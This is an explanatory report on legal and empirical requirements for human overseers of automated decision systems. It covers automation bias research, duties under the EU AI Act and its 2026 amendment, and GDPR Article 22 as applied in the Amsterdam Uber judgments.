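# Legal requirements for the competence, training and automation-bias awareness of human overseers

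## What an overseer must be able to do, and how that capacity is lost

Many laws require a person to oversee any automated system that an organisation uses for a consequential task, such as deciding who gets a loan, flying an aircraft, reading a mammogram or searching luggage. Some also require that the overseer be competent, trained or, as in the EU AI Act (the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence), aware that people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Pilots and readers of medical images have worked under competence rules for decades, but such rules are mostly new for people who review the output of AI systems.

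An overseer here is a person whom an organisation assigns to monitor an automated system or review its outputs, with power to override them. At a bank, for example, an AI system may recommend approving or refusing each loan application, and a loan officer who sees the recommendation beside the applicant's file can overrule it. She has to be able to judge a credit file unaided, or she has nothing to compare the recommendation with. She also has to know roughly where the system goes wrong, perhaps with applicants who have short credit histories, and to check the fortieth file of the day as carefully as the first. When she disagrees with the recommendation, she has to work out which view is better and be willing to override the system, even though that takes time and she may have to defend her decision to a manager. The bank can teach her credit assessment and the system's weaknesses, but whether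 she keeps checking carefully and is willing to overrule the system depends at least as much on her workload and what the bank rewards as on training.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output of an automated system. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a study of doctors and their prescribing software, defines two sorts of error that result. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong. For example, a loan officer refuses a loan because the system counted a debt, even though a letter in the file confirms that the applicant has repaid it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the system usually marks doubtful payslips but fails to mark a forged one, and the officer accepts it.

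Omission errors may be harder to train away than commission errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in all. In one of them, experienced radiologists were less likely than beginners to accept a wrong rating that overstated the risk of cancer, but omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience.

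That experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, also produced some of the starkest figures for the size of the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. However, the product was fictitious, and its high error rate makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary clinical work.

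Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they use a different denominator. Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each, first without advice and then with advice that was wrong 30% of the time. The doctors switched from a correct prescription to an incorrect one in 5.2% of all 520 cases. But the advice was wrong in only about 156 of those cases, and the doctors had been right beforehand about half the time. If they were as accurate on these cases as on the rest, bad advice could have spoiled a correct decision about 80 times, and it did so about 27 times, or a third. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a similar headline rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI help after a two-week gap. Time pressure made the errors resulting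 from these reversals larger, but did not make the reversals more frequent.

When the decision is a number, researchers can also measure partial reliance using the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves from her initial estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. If the loan officer's initial credit limit is 10,000 euros, the system recommends 20,000 and she settles on 15,000, the weight is 5,000 / 10,000, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of around 0.3 for advice in general, and about 0.54 for general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI. The right weight depends on how good the advice is, so neither figure is good or bad in itself. Calculating the weight requires the officer to record her own estimate before she sees the recommendation.

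People over-rely on AI partly because checking its output takes effort. Romeo and Conti report that the risk grows when the overseer is overloaded or the output is hard to verify, and that professional experience is the best protection, though only a partial one. They describe a study by Horowitz and Kahn in which people who knew very little about AI tended to distrust it, those with moderate knowledge over-relied on it the most, and those with extensive knowledge relied on it in the most balanced way. The study compared different people, so it does not show what happens when someone takes a course, but it gives reason to doubt that a little instruction is always better than none.

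Automation bias also does not appear consistently. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that studies with similar levels of automation reached different conclusions about whether domain experts show it. In a Dutch experiment included in Romeo and Conti's review, participants deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts deferred to the algorithm selectively, following a low score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. A loan officer with that habit would often overrule the system and still let its worst decisions through.

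### Complacency, fading attention and lost skill

Romeo and Conti use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, for simplicity. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that most later work starts from, describe them as overlapping but distinguishable. Complacency arises when a person has several things to do at once and her manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a loan officer who also answers the telephone gradually stops opening the files. Automation bias appears in the decision itself, as when the officer has the file open but still follows the recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey found both in novices and experts, and gave attention a central role in both. They also concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is a problem for a law that relies on training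 as the remedy.

Attention here requires taking in the information as well as opening it. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, point to experiments in which people had called up enough information to see that the automation was wrong but still made the error. A log of the officer opening the repayment letter would therefore not prove that she took it in.

Two further problems can occur even when an overseer does not trust the system too much. The first is what psychologists call "vigilance decrement", the decline in detection as someone keeps watching for rare events. An officer with no other duties and a healthy suspicion of the software may still miss more in her third hour than in her first. The second, skill decay, is slower. After two years of reviewing recommendations, she may no longer be able to work out from raw accounts what a self-employed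 applicant can afford. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and overdependence, a settled habit of relying on the system instead of one's own thinking. Each can occur without the other, and either can erode skill. Researchers have measured this loss of skill in pilots and doctors.

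These problems need different remedies, and a lecture on automation bias provides none of them. The remedy for complacency is fewer competing duties; for the vigilance decrement, shorter sessions; and for decaying skill, practice on files with the recommendation hidden.

### Rejecting sound advice

An overseer can also fail by overruling a system that is right, which Goddard calls an error of dismissal. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, places automation bias at one end of a spectrum and "algorithm aversion" at the other, meaning a distrust that persists even after people have seen the algorithm do better than they do. In Goddard's experiment, the advice was wrong 30% of the time but still raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%. A doctor who never changed a prescription because of the advice would have made no commission errors,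 but would have missed all of that improvement.

So a loan officer cannot show competence by overruling often, and a course that only warns her about the machine may push her from trusting it too much to trusting it too little. Something like this happened in another experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, in which participants who met a system's weaknesses before its strengths made fewer errors of over-reliance but underrated what it could do. She needs to be able to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and on average people seem not to do this well enough. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continuously updated meta-analysis, finds that humans and AI together perform about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone.

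### Why a more reliable system makes oversight harder

Reducing a system's errors is only a partial remedy for automation bias. Lyell and colleagues explain that highly accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias, so the person is less likely to catch a failure when one occurs. The officer's trust is reasonable, since the system is usually right, but she now rarely meets an error and gets little practice in recognising one.

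The overseer also gets little feedback. If she wrongly approves a loan, the default may come a year later, and it doesn't prove she made a mistake, because some sound loans default too. If she wrongly refuses one, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

To illustrate how much this changes the officer's role, suppose she reviews 11,000 files a year. With the older system, one recommendation in ten is wrong and she catches 80% of the errors. The bank then buys a better system, which is wrong once in 200 files, and her detection rate (the share of errors she catches) drops to 20%.

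| | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per year | 1,100 | 55 |
| Errors she catches | 880 | 11 |
| Errors she misses | 220 | 44 |

The bank's customers are better off with the new system, even though their overseer has become much worse at her job. But she now adds very little herself, and she can easily do more harm than good by dismissing sound recommendations. The new system makes 10,945 sound recommendations a year. If she wrongly overturns one in a thousand of them, her 11 new errors cancel out the 11 she caught. (This treats all errors as equally bad, but the ones she catches may be the gravest.) A law that relies on her as a safeguard depends on how she handles the roughly 55 files out of 11,000 that the system gets wrong, and no one knows in advance which files those are.

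### Five kinds of evidence of competence

A regulator who wants to know whether the bank's officer is competent has to go by some kind of record. The records that organisations can produce differ greatly in what they prove. From weakest to strongest:

1. Information was supplied. The bank sent her the system's manual and a page on automation bias. This proves that she could have read them.
2. A course was attended. She sat through a two-hour session, or clicked to the end of an online module. This proves exposure to the material, and perhaps that the bank spent money on it.
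3. A knowledge test was passed. She can define a commission error and name the applicants for whom the system is least accurate. This proves that she knew these things on the day.
4. The task was performed to standard under examination, in what aviation and some other fields call a proficiency check. An examiner gives her 60 loan files, some with wrong recommendations and some with problems that the system has not flagged, and sets a pass mark for errors caught and another for sound recommendations wrongly overturned. This proves that she can do the job when she knows that someone is watching.
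5. Performance was measured in live work. The bank places seeded errors, known mistakes planted to see whether she catches them, among her ordinary files, or has a colleague decide a sample of her cases again without seeing the recommendation. This proves what she does on a normal working day.

The widest gap on this scale is between the knowledge test and the proficiency check. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling or an attitude, and people's behaviour can differ from their attitudes. In one of the experiments in Romeo and Conti's review, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it anyway. A written test about the dangers of trusting AI would presumably have missed this reliance, because the radiologists would have done well on it.

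The officer's override rate is the easiest live figure to collect, but it means little by itself because a rate of 1% fits both an excellent system with an alert officer and a mediocre system with an inattentive one. Seeded errors avoid that ambiguity, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If she catches 16 out of 20, her observed detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Live results also reflect her working conditions as well as her ability. An officer who comfortably passed her proficiency check may catch almost nothing at 90 seconds a file, leaving the bank without effective oversight even though she is competent. A regulator would need the examination result as well as the live figures to tell whether she needed retraining or a shorter queue.

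All of this evidence becomes outdated. Skills fade, the bank updates the system, and its weaknesses may no longer be the ones the officer learned about. Some regimes therefore impose a recurrent requirement, a duty to train or be tested again at fixed intervals. Without one, the bank could keep presenting a certificate that the officer earned on software it has since replaced.

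## The EU AI Act: system limits, automation bias and necessary competence

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but nearly all of its rules on overseers apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring, education and recruitment.

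Suppose an employer buys a system that scores applicants' CVs and recommends whom to interview, and the employer assigns a recruiter to oversee it. Compliance guides such as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations* give CV screening as a typical Annex III use. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer, and each must supply part of what the recruiter needs to oversee the system well.

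### What the system must enable the overseer to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, whose fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
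- (b) remain aware of possible automation bias, particularly when the output is information or a recommendation for a human decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

An inspector could check points (d) and (e) in a few minutes by overriding a recommendation and pressing the stop button. Point (c) depends largely on how the provider presents and explains the scores. Points (a) and (b) are harder to check because they concern what the recruiter knows and keeps in mind.

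The information overseers need for point (a) comes from the instructions for use, which Article 13 requires the provider to supply. These must state how accurate the system is, by which measures, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. "When appropriate", they must give its performance for specific groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures and any built-in means of collecting and interpreting the system's logs.

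For example, the instructions might state that the recommendation matches an expert panel's verdict for 90% of applicants overall, but for only 70% of those who trained abroad. The recruiter can learn this, and her employer can test whether she knows it. She can then read the CVs of applicants who trained abroad most carefully, although the figures do not show which recommendations are wrong.

Monitoring the system is harder than knowing its limits. If the recruiter reviews 30 applications a month from people who trained abroad, she should expect about nine wrong recommendations. A month with twelve might mean that the system has deteriorated, but chance alone would produce twelve or more about one month in six. She would also have to recognise every error to count it. Even an attentive recruiter therefore cannot do the monitoring that point (a) describes from her own caseload, and needs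 figures that the employer or provider has pooled from many users.

Point (b) covers automation bias, the only psychological bias that the Act names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first rule of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The verb "remain" suggests that a warning on the recruiter's first day is not enough. But the provision asks only for awareness, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

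The Act doesn't tell providers how to make overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow ideas from American efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts, such as adding reminders to the software, slowing the pace of work, simplifying tasks and recording decisions, which may reveal a pattern. For instance, a CV-screening system could require the recruiter to record her own view before showing her the score.

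Article 14 does not mention the opposite error of rejecting sound advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human mistakes as long as these do not shift decisions to the machine. A cautious provider might then design its system to encourage users to overrule it too often. This would harm the employer and any good candidate whom the system recommended but the recruiter turned down.

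### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 also requires the system's logs to identify those people, but does not require a CV-screening system to log who oversaw it.

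A false match leads to action only if both people accept it. If each independently spots 60% of false matches, together they stop 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). They also reject more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 5% of these, the pair reject 9.75%. But the gain depends on independent judgements, and automation bias may lead both people to accept the same false matches. The Act requires them to verify "separately", but does not require the deployer to hide the system's confidence score or the first person's verdict from the second.

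The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can do great harm. The exemption removes only the separate verification by two people, so deployers still have a general duty to assign competent overseers. Article 26(10) also prohibits police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of a system that identifies people after the event, for example from recorded footage.

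### What the deployer owes

Article 26(2), as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's main duty. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Competence, training, authority and support are four separate requirements. A recruiter may have taken the training but lack the competence to judge an engineer's CV. She may be able to judge it but lack the authority to reinstate a rejected applicant without a manager's signature, or lack support because she has only 20 seconds for each CV. The wording requires the assigned person to *have* all four, so an employer could not fully answer a complaint by showing that it had tried to train her.

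The Act does not define "necessary". Recital 91 gives one hint by including an adequate level of AI literacy in the competence that overseers need. Recitals are part of the Act's explanatory preamble, so they help courts interpret the law but do not create duties themselves. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

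Article 14(3) provides for two kinds of oversight measure: those the provider builds into the system and those the provider identifies for the deployer to implement. The duties divide roughly as follows.

| What the recruiter needs | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system's limits | States them in the instructions (Article 13) | Trains her and monitors the system (Article 26(2) and (5)) |
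| Awareness of automation bias | Enables it through design and instructions (Article 14(4)(b)) | Disputed |
| Professional skill | May specify it as an oversight measure (Article 14(3)) | Selects and trains her (Article 26(2)) |
| Ability to overrule | Builds the function (Article 14(4)(d)) | Gives her the authority (Article 26(2)) |
| Time for each case | May specify it as an oversight measure (Article 14(3)) | Provides "necessary support" (Article 26(2)) |
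| Records of use | Builds in logging (Article 12) | Keeps logs under its control for at least six months (Article 26(6)) |

The division follows from the Act's origin in product safety law, which mainly regulates whoever puts a product on the market. It is poorly suited to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list causes including tiredness, conscientiousness, accountability for results, training, workload, task difficulty and screen design. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, and the deployer controls most of the rest.

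Some deployers seem unaware of their share of the duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant's article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes "That is the vendor's job" as a misconception among deployers of Annex III systems. This is one adviser's experience of clients who had sought help, so it does not show how common the belief is.

### Must the deployer address automation bias?

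The Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14, which binds the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer nevertheless has a duty to make its overseers aware of it. Article 26(2) does not explain which competence, training and support are "necessary", so a court has to look elsewhere in the Act. Article 14 describes what overseers should be able to do, and lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name there. The competence that Article 26(2) requires should therefore include awareness of automation bias, at least as far as the deployer controls its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier find this reading plausible but do not claim that it is settled law.

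Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will read their duty more narrowly, as a duty only to notify. The provider would then comply by including a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, and the employer by passing the manual on. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and an untested warning may have no effect.

The narrower reading is stronger for deployers than for providers, because lawmakers included "automation bias" in Article 14 but not in Article 26, where they could easily have repeated it. A company facing a large fine could reasonably object to a duty that follows only from reading the two articles together.

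An authority may not need to win this argument, because it could achieve much the same result in two other ways. Article 26(1) requires the employer to use the system according to its instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to include the oversight measures. If the provider specifies that recruiters must practise on CVs with planted errors, an employer that skips the practice is in breach, whatever "competence" means. But this depends on what the provider writes, and a provider that demands a week of training may lose customers to one that demands an hour.

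The other route is the word "support". An employer that gives a recruiter 20 seconds to review each CV has arguably failed to support them, even if nobody mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, so a duty limited to awareness would miss one of the more promising remedies.

The legislative history does little to explain the clause on automation bias, which was already in the Commission's draft of 21 April 2021. That draft noted that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had called in October 2020 for more effort against bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier found the discussion largely generic. They found a fuller explanation in an opinion of the European Parliament. It warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement and lose opportunities to develop their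 skills, and it called for "meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training" to overcome automation bias.

Since training is mostly the deployer's task, the opinion somewhat supports the broader reading. But it came from one institution, and the recitals of the final Act do not include its explanation. Negotiators also discussed moving a significant part of the oversight responsibility to deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not do this.

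### AI literacy and the 2026 amendment

Article 4, on AI literacy, is much broader than Article 26(2). It covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots, and everyone who operates or uses those systems on their behalf. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks.

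The original text, which applied from 2 February 2025, required organisations to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that these people had a sufficient level of AI literacy. This was already a duty of effort, though it aimed at a level staff should reach.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing the literacy duty from organisations. Instead, the Commission and the member states would encourage organisations to provide sufficient literacy through training opportunities, information and other non-binding measures. According to a compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the reasons were that a single solution did not suit every organisation and that the duty burdened smaller companies in particular.

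The final law restored a duty on organisations but made it less demanding. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". A new sentence states that this duty does not require them to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of member-state representatives must adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

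The *AI literacy* guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that organisations need no standardised course, external certificate or AI officer, and that supervisory authorities will not routinely check their measures in advance. It recommends that organisations record the training they gave, including its content, length and participants, then evaluate it and offer refreshers as systems change. The suggested topics range from the basics of AI to training for particular roles. They do not include automation bias, although the guidance does not present the list as exhaustive.

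The records that the Bundesnetzagentur recommends would mostly prove attendance at training. But the regulator also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it results in harm, which gives organisations a reason to do more than keep such records.

### Does the amendment weaken Article 26(2)?

The argument that the literacy change affects Article 26(2) rests on recital 91. If the necessary competence includes adequate AI literacy, and lawmakers have since decided that no individual has to reach a specific level of it, an employer could argue that its recruiter does not have to either. The drafting history slightly supports this argument. In February 2026 the Council of the European Union was considering a recital under which the literacy change would leave duties such as Article 26(2) unaffected, but the final recital on AI literacy does not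 mention Article 26(2).

However, this argument is weak. The new sentence begins with "This obligation", which refers to the obligation in Article 4. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendment did not change Article 26(2). Article 26(2) was also never written as a literacy duty. It concerns the particular people who oversee a high-risk system, and it also requires that they have authority and support, which have nothing to do with literacy. The missing recital may have seemed unnecessary once organisations again had their own literacy duty, and in any case the absence of a recital cannot repeal an article.

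The law still requires the recruiter to be competent, but the amendment has temporarily weakened her position in practice because it also postponed Article 26(2). Until that duty applies, the softened Article 4 is the Act's only training duty that binds her employer.

### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. The technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were both late. Because of the postponement, no regulator has yet enforced Article 14 or Article 26(2), and there is no evidence on whether these articles improve overseers' performance.

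Many systems will be exempt from the duties even after those dates. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A private employer that installs a CV-screening system in 2029 may therefore have no duties to its recruiter under Article 26(2) if the same system first reached a customer in 2027 and its design has not changed since. Frequent updates will presumably end the exemption for many products, depending on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

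Aircraft, vehicles and, since the amendment, machinery fall largely outside these articles, because the Act leaves most requirements for them to the laws for each sector. When the Commission makes detailed rules under those laws, it must take account of the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Article 26 is in a different part, so the Commission is not obliged to carry over the deployer's duty to assign competent people. Aviation has its own strict competence rules, but not every sector does.

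Providers can also classify a listed system as not high-risk if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports an assessment a person has already made. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias may lead people to over-rely on such a system too, and that Article 14 no longer applies once the system is outside the high-risk category. CV-screening systems should rarely qualify for this exception, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

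### Fines

A provider that breaches Article 13 or 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, faces a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The maximum is therefore 60 million euros for an employer with a turnover of 2 billion, and 240,000 euros for a small firm with a turnover of 8 million. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover.

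Article 4 is not on the list of duties that carry the 15-million-euro fine. Member states can still set their own penalties for breaching it, because Article 99(1) covers any infringement of the Act. The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office impose the 15-million-euro fine on companies it supervises directly for breaching any provision that applies to them, including Article 4. These are mainly the largest online platforms and companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. They do not include ordinary employers using someone else's software.

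Under Article 99(7), authorities setting a fine must consider the organisation's degree of responsibility, given the measures it took, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. Article 26 does not require employers to keep training records, but an employer without them would find it harder to ask for leniency.

### What the Act does not specify

The high-risk rules set no syllabus, examination, minimum hours of training or interval for retraining or retesting overseers. They also set no minimum detection rate or maximum number of cases per hour. Article 26(2) requires the overseer to be competent but leaves the deployer to decide what evidence of competence to collect.

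There is a case for this restraint, because the same sentence has to cover recruiters, loan officers and border guards, and no single syllabus would suit them all. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that prescribing the same awareness measures for every system would miss important differences in context. The Act could still have required each deployer to write its own standard and test overseers against it.

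Other documents may supply some of the detail. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 14, and since the amendment its task expressly includes Article 26. A draft European standard and Spanish guidance also deal with oversight.

Checks before use mainly cover the system. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may currently need an assessment by an outside body, so the provider of a CV-screening system assesses its own compliance with Article 14, and nobody examines the recruiter who oversees it. An authority would probably look at her competence only after a complaint or an incident, and would then find it hard to prove what she was aware of.

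### An employer with a CV-screening system

Suppose the employer receives 12,000 applications a year, and the system recommends rejecting 9,000 of them. The provider launched the system in 2028, so the high-risk rules apply in full. Before the system goes live, the employer must get the instructions, choose a recruiter who can judge CVs for the jobs being filled, teach her where the system is weak, and give her the power to reinstate rejected applicants. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the system, and inform workers and their representatives if the system will affect existing staff, for example when they apply for promotion.

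It then has to decide how much time she gets. Reading all 9,000 rejected CVs for four minutes each would take 600 hours, roughly a third of a full-time job. At 20 seconds each it would take 50 hours. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires her to open every CV, so the employer might prefer a sample of 5%, or 450 CVs, which at four minutes each takes 30 hours. (Data protection law may require more of a reviewer.)

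If the system wrongly rejects 4% of the 9,000, or 360 people, about 18 of them will be in the sample. A recruiter with a detection rate of 50% would find nine. That might be enough to reveal a pattern, such as repeated rejections of people with foreign degrees, and the employer could then alert the provider or stop using the system. The other 351 applicants would remain rejected unless someone reopened their files. The Act does not make clear whether the recruiter's oversight is meant to correct individual decisions or to detect a faulty system, and the two tasks require different skills and very different amounts of time.

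Knowing the system's limits also takes judgement that the instructions cannot supply. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The recruiter has to decide whether this is a warning sign or chance. The provider's threshold does not bind her, because EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics. To make that decision competently, she needs to know more than the 80% rule.

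Some employers will paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot instead of using specialist software. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and ranking job applicants with a chatbot probably qualifies. The employer would then have to write the instructions, establish how accurately the chatbot ranks CVs, and design the oversight measures, including those against automation bias. The chatbot's developer does not have to help the employer or hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

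## Data protection and platform work law: when a reviewer's competence counts

An employer that assigns an incompetent overseer will breach Article 26(2) of the AI Act. Under European data protection law, the overseer's competence also helps determine which rules apply. That law restricts significant decisions made by a machine alone, which gives companies a reason to put a human reviewer at the end of an automated process. But if the reviewer cannot judge the cases or has no power to change the result, the law may still treat the decision as made by the machine alone.

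### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the loss of a job or the refusal of a loan. Regulators read this as a prohibition with three exceptions. A company may let software decide if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

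A reviewer's involvement before a decision may therefore take the decision outside Article 22, and her review afterwards may be the human intervention that the person affected has a right to.

A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions seems easy to evade, since a company could pay someone to click "approve" all day. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018), also known as WP251. The guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The review should also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary of the 2017 draft, *Article 29 Working Party Releases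 Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

"Competence" is ambiguous here, because lawyers also use the word for the legal power to decide. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber cases, describes the reviewer in clearer Dutch terms as "bevoegd en bekwaam" (authorised and capable). As under the AI Act, the reviewer needs both skill and authority. The guidelines do not prescribe a qualification, course or examination, and they do not bind the courts.

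A reviewer at the end of the process may not be enough. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The agency might therefore be subject to Article 22 even when a competent loan officer makes the final decision, if that officer nearly always follows the score.

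The EU may soon change the article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify EU data law. The proposal would let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. The EU had not adopted it by June 2026. National officials were still negotiating the Council of the European Union's compromise text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), in late May. In June, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was trimming the articles, expanding the recitals and leaving more interpretation to regulators. (The AI Act amendment adopted that summer is a separate law.) The Commission's version keeps the word "solely", so the reviewer's competence would still matter, but it would matter less because more companies could lawfully do without a reviewer.

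### What Uber could not show about its reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has examined a reviewer's competence more fully than any other court. On 4 April 2023 it gave three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. Two concerned drivers' access to their data. In the third, four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

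The drivers had lost this argument in the district court in 2021. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the court that its software only detected possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. Uber said it closed an account only if two members of the team agreed. The court accepted this and found that humans had been meaningfully involved.

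Uber gave a similar account on appeal, and the procedure it described was respectable on paper. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes software that applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, after which two members of the operational risk team had to agree on a decision. The protocols required them to look beyond the software's information for other facts that might confirm fraud or rule it out.

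This time the court wanted evidence that the procedure had worked as described. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from the group that brought the cases, quotes the judgment in English. The court found that Uber had not made "clear what the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees in question are", so the evidence of actual human intervention was insufficient. The reviewers worked in Kraków, Poland, and the court saw no sign that they had contacted three of the four drivers or let them respond. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

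The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". This overturned the earlier finding, and the decisions counted as solely automated (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). Uber had broken Article 22 in those three drivers' cases.

Uber's mistake was partly that it offered too little proof. It knew who its reviewers were, what training they had received and how often they cleared a driver, and the drivers had no way to find out. A company in that position can hardly expect a court to accept a description of its protocols without evidence. Training records might have helped, as might notes from the drivers' files showing that a reviewer had checked a suspicious trip against other information. But the court does not seem to have specified how much a reviewer needed to know, and its reported objections concerned who the reviewers were and what they did, not how often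 they were right.

The fourth driver lost. Uber stated that a personal interview had taken place before the deactivation. The driver did not dispute this, and the court found it enough to make human intervention plausible. The reported reasoning does not mention the interviewer's qualifications. Competence therefore seems to have been one sign of a genuine review, and a company could rely on another sign instead.

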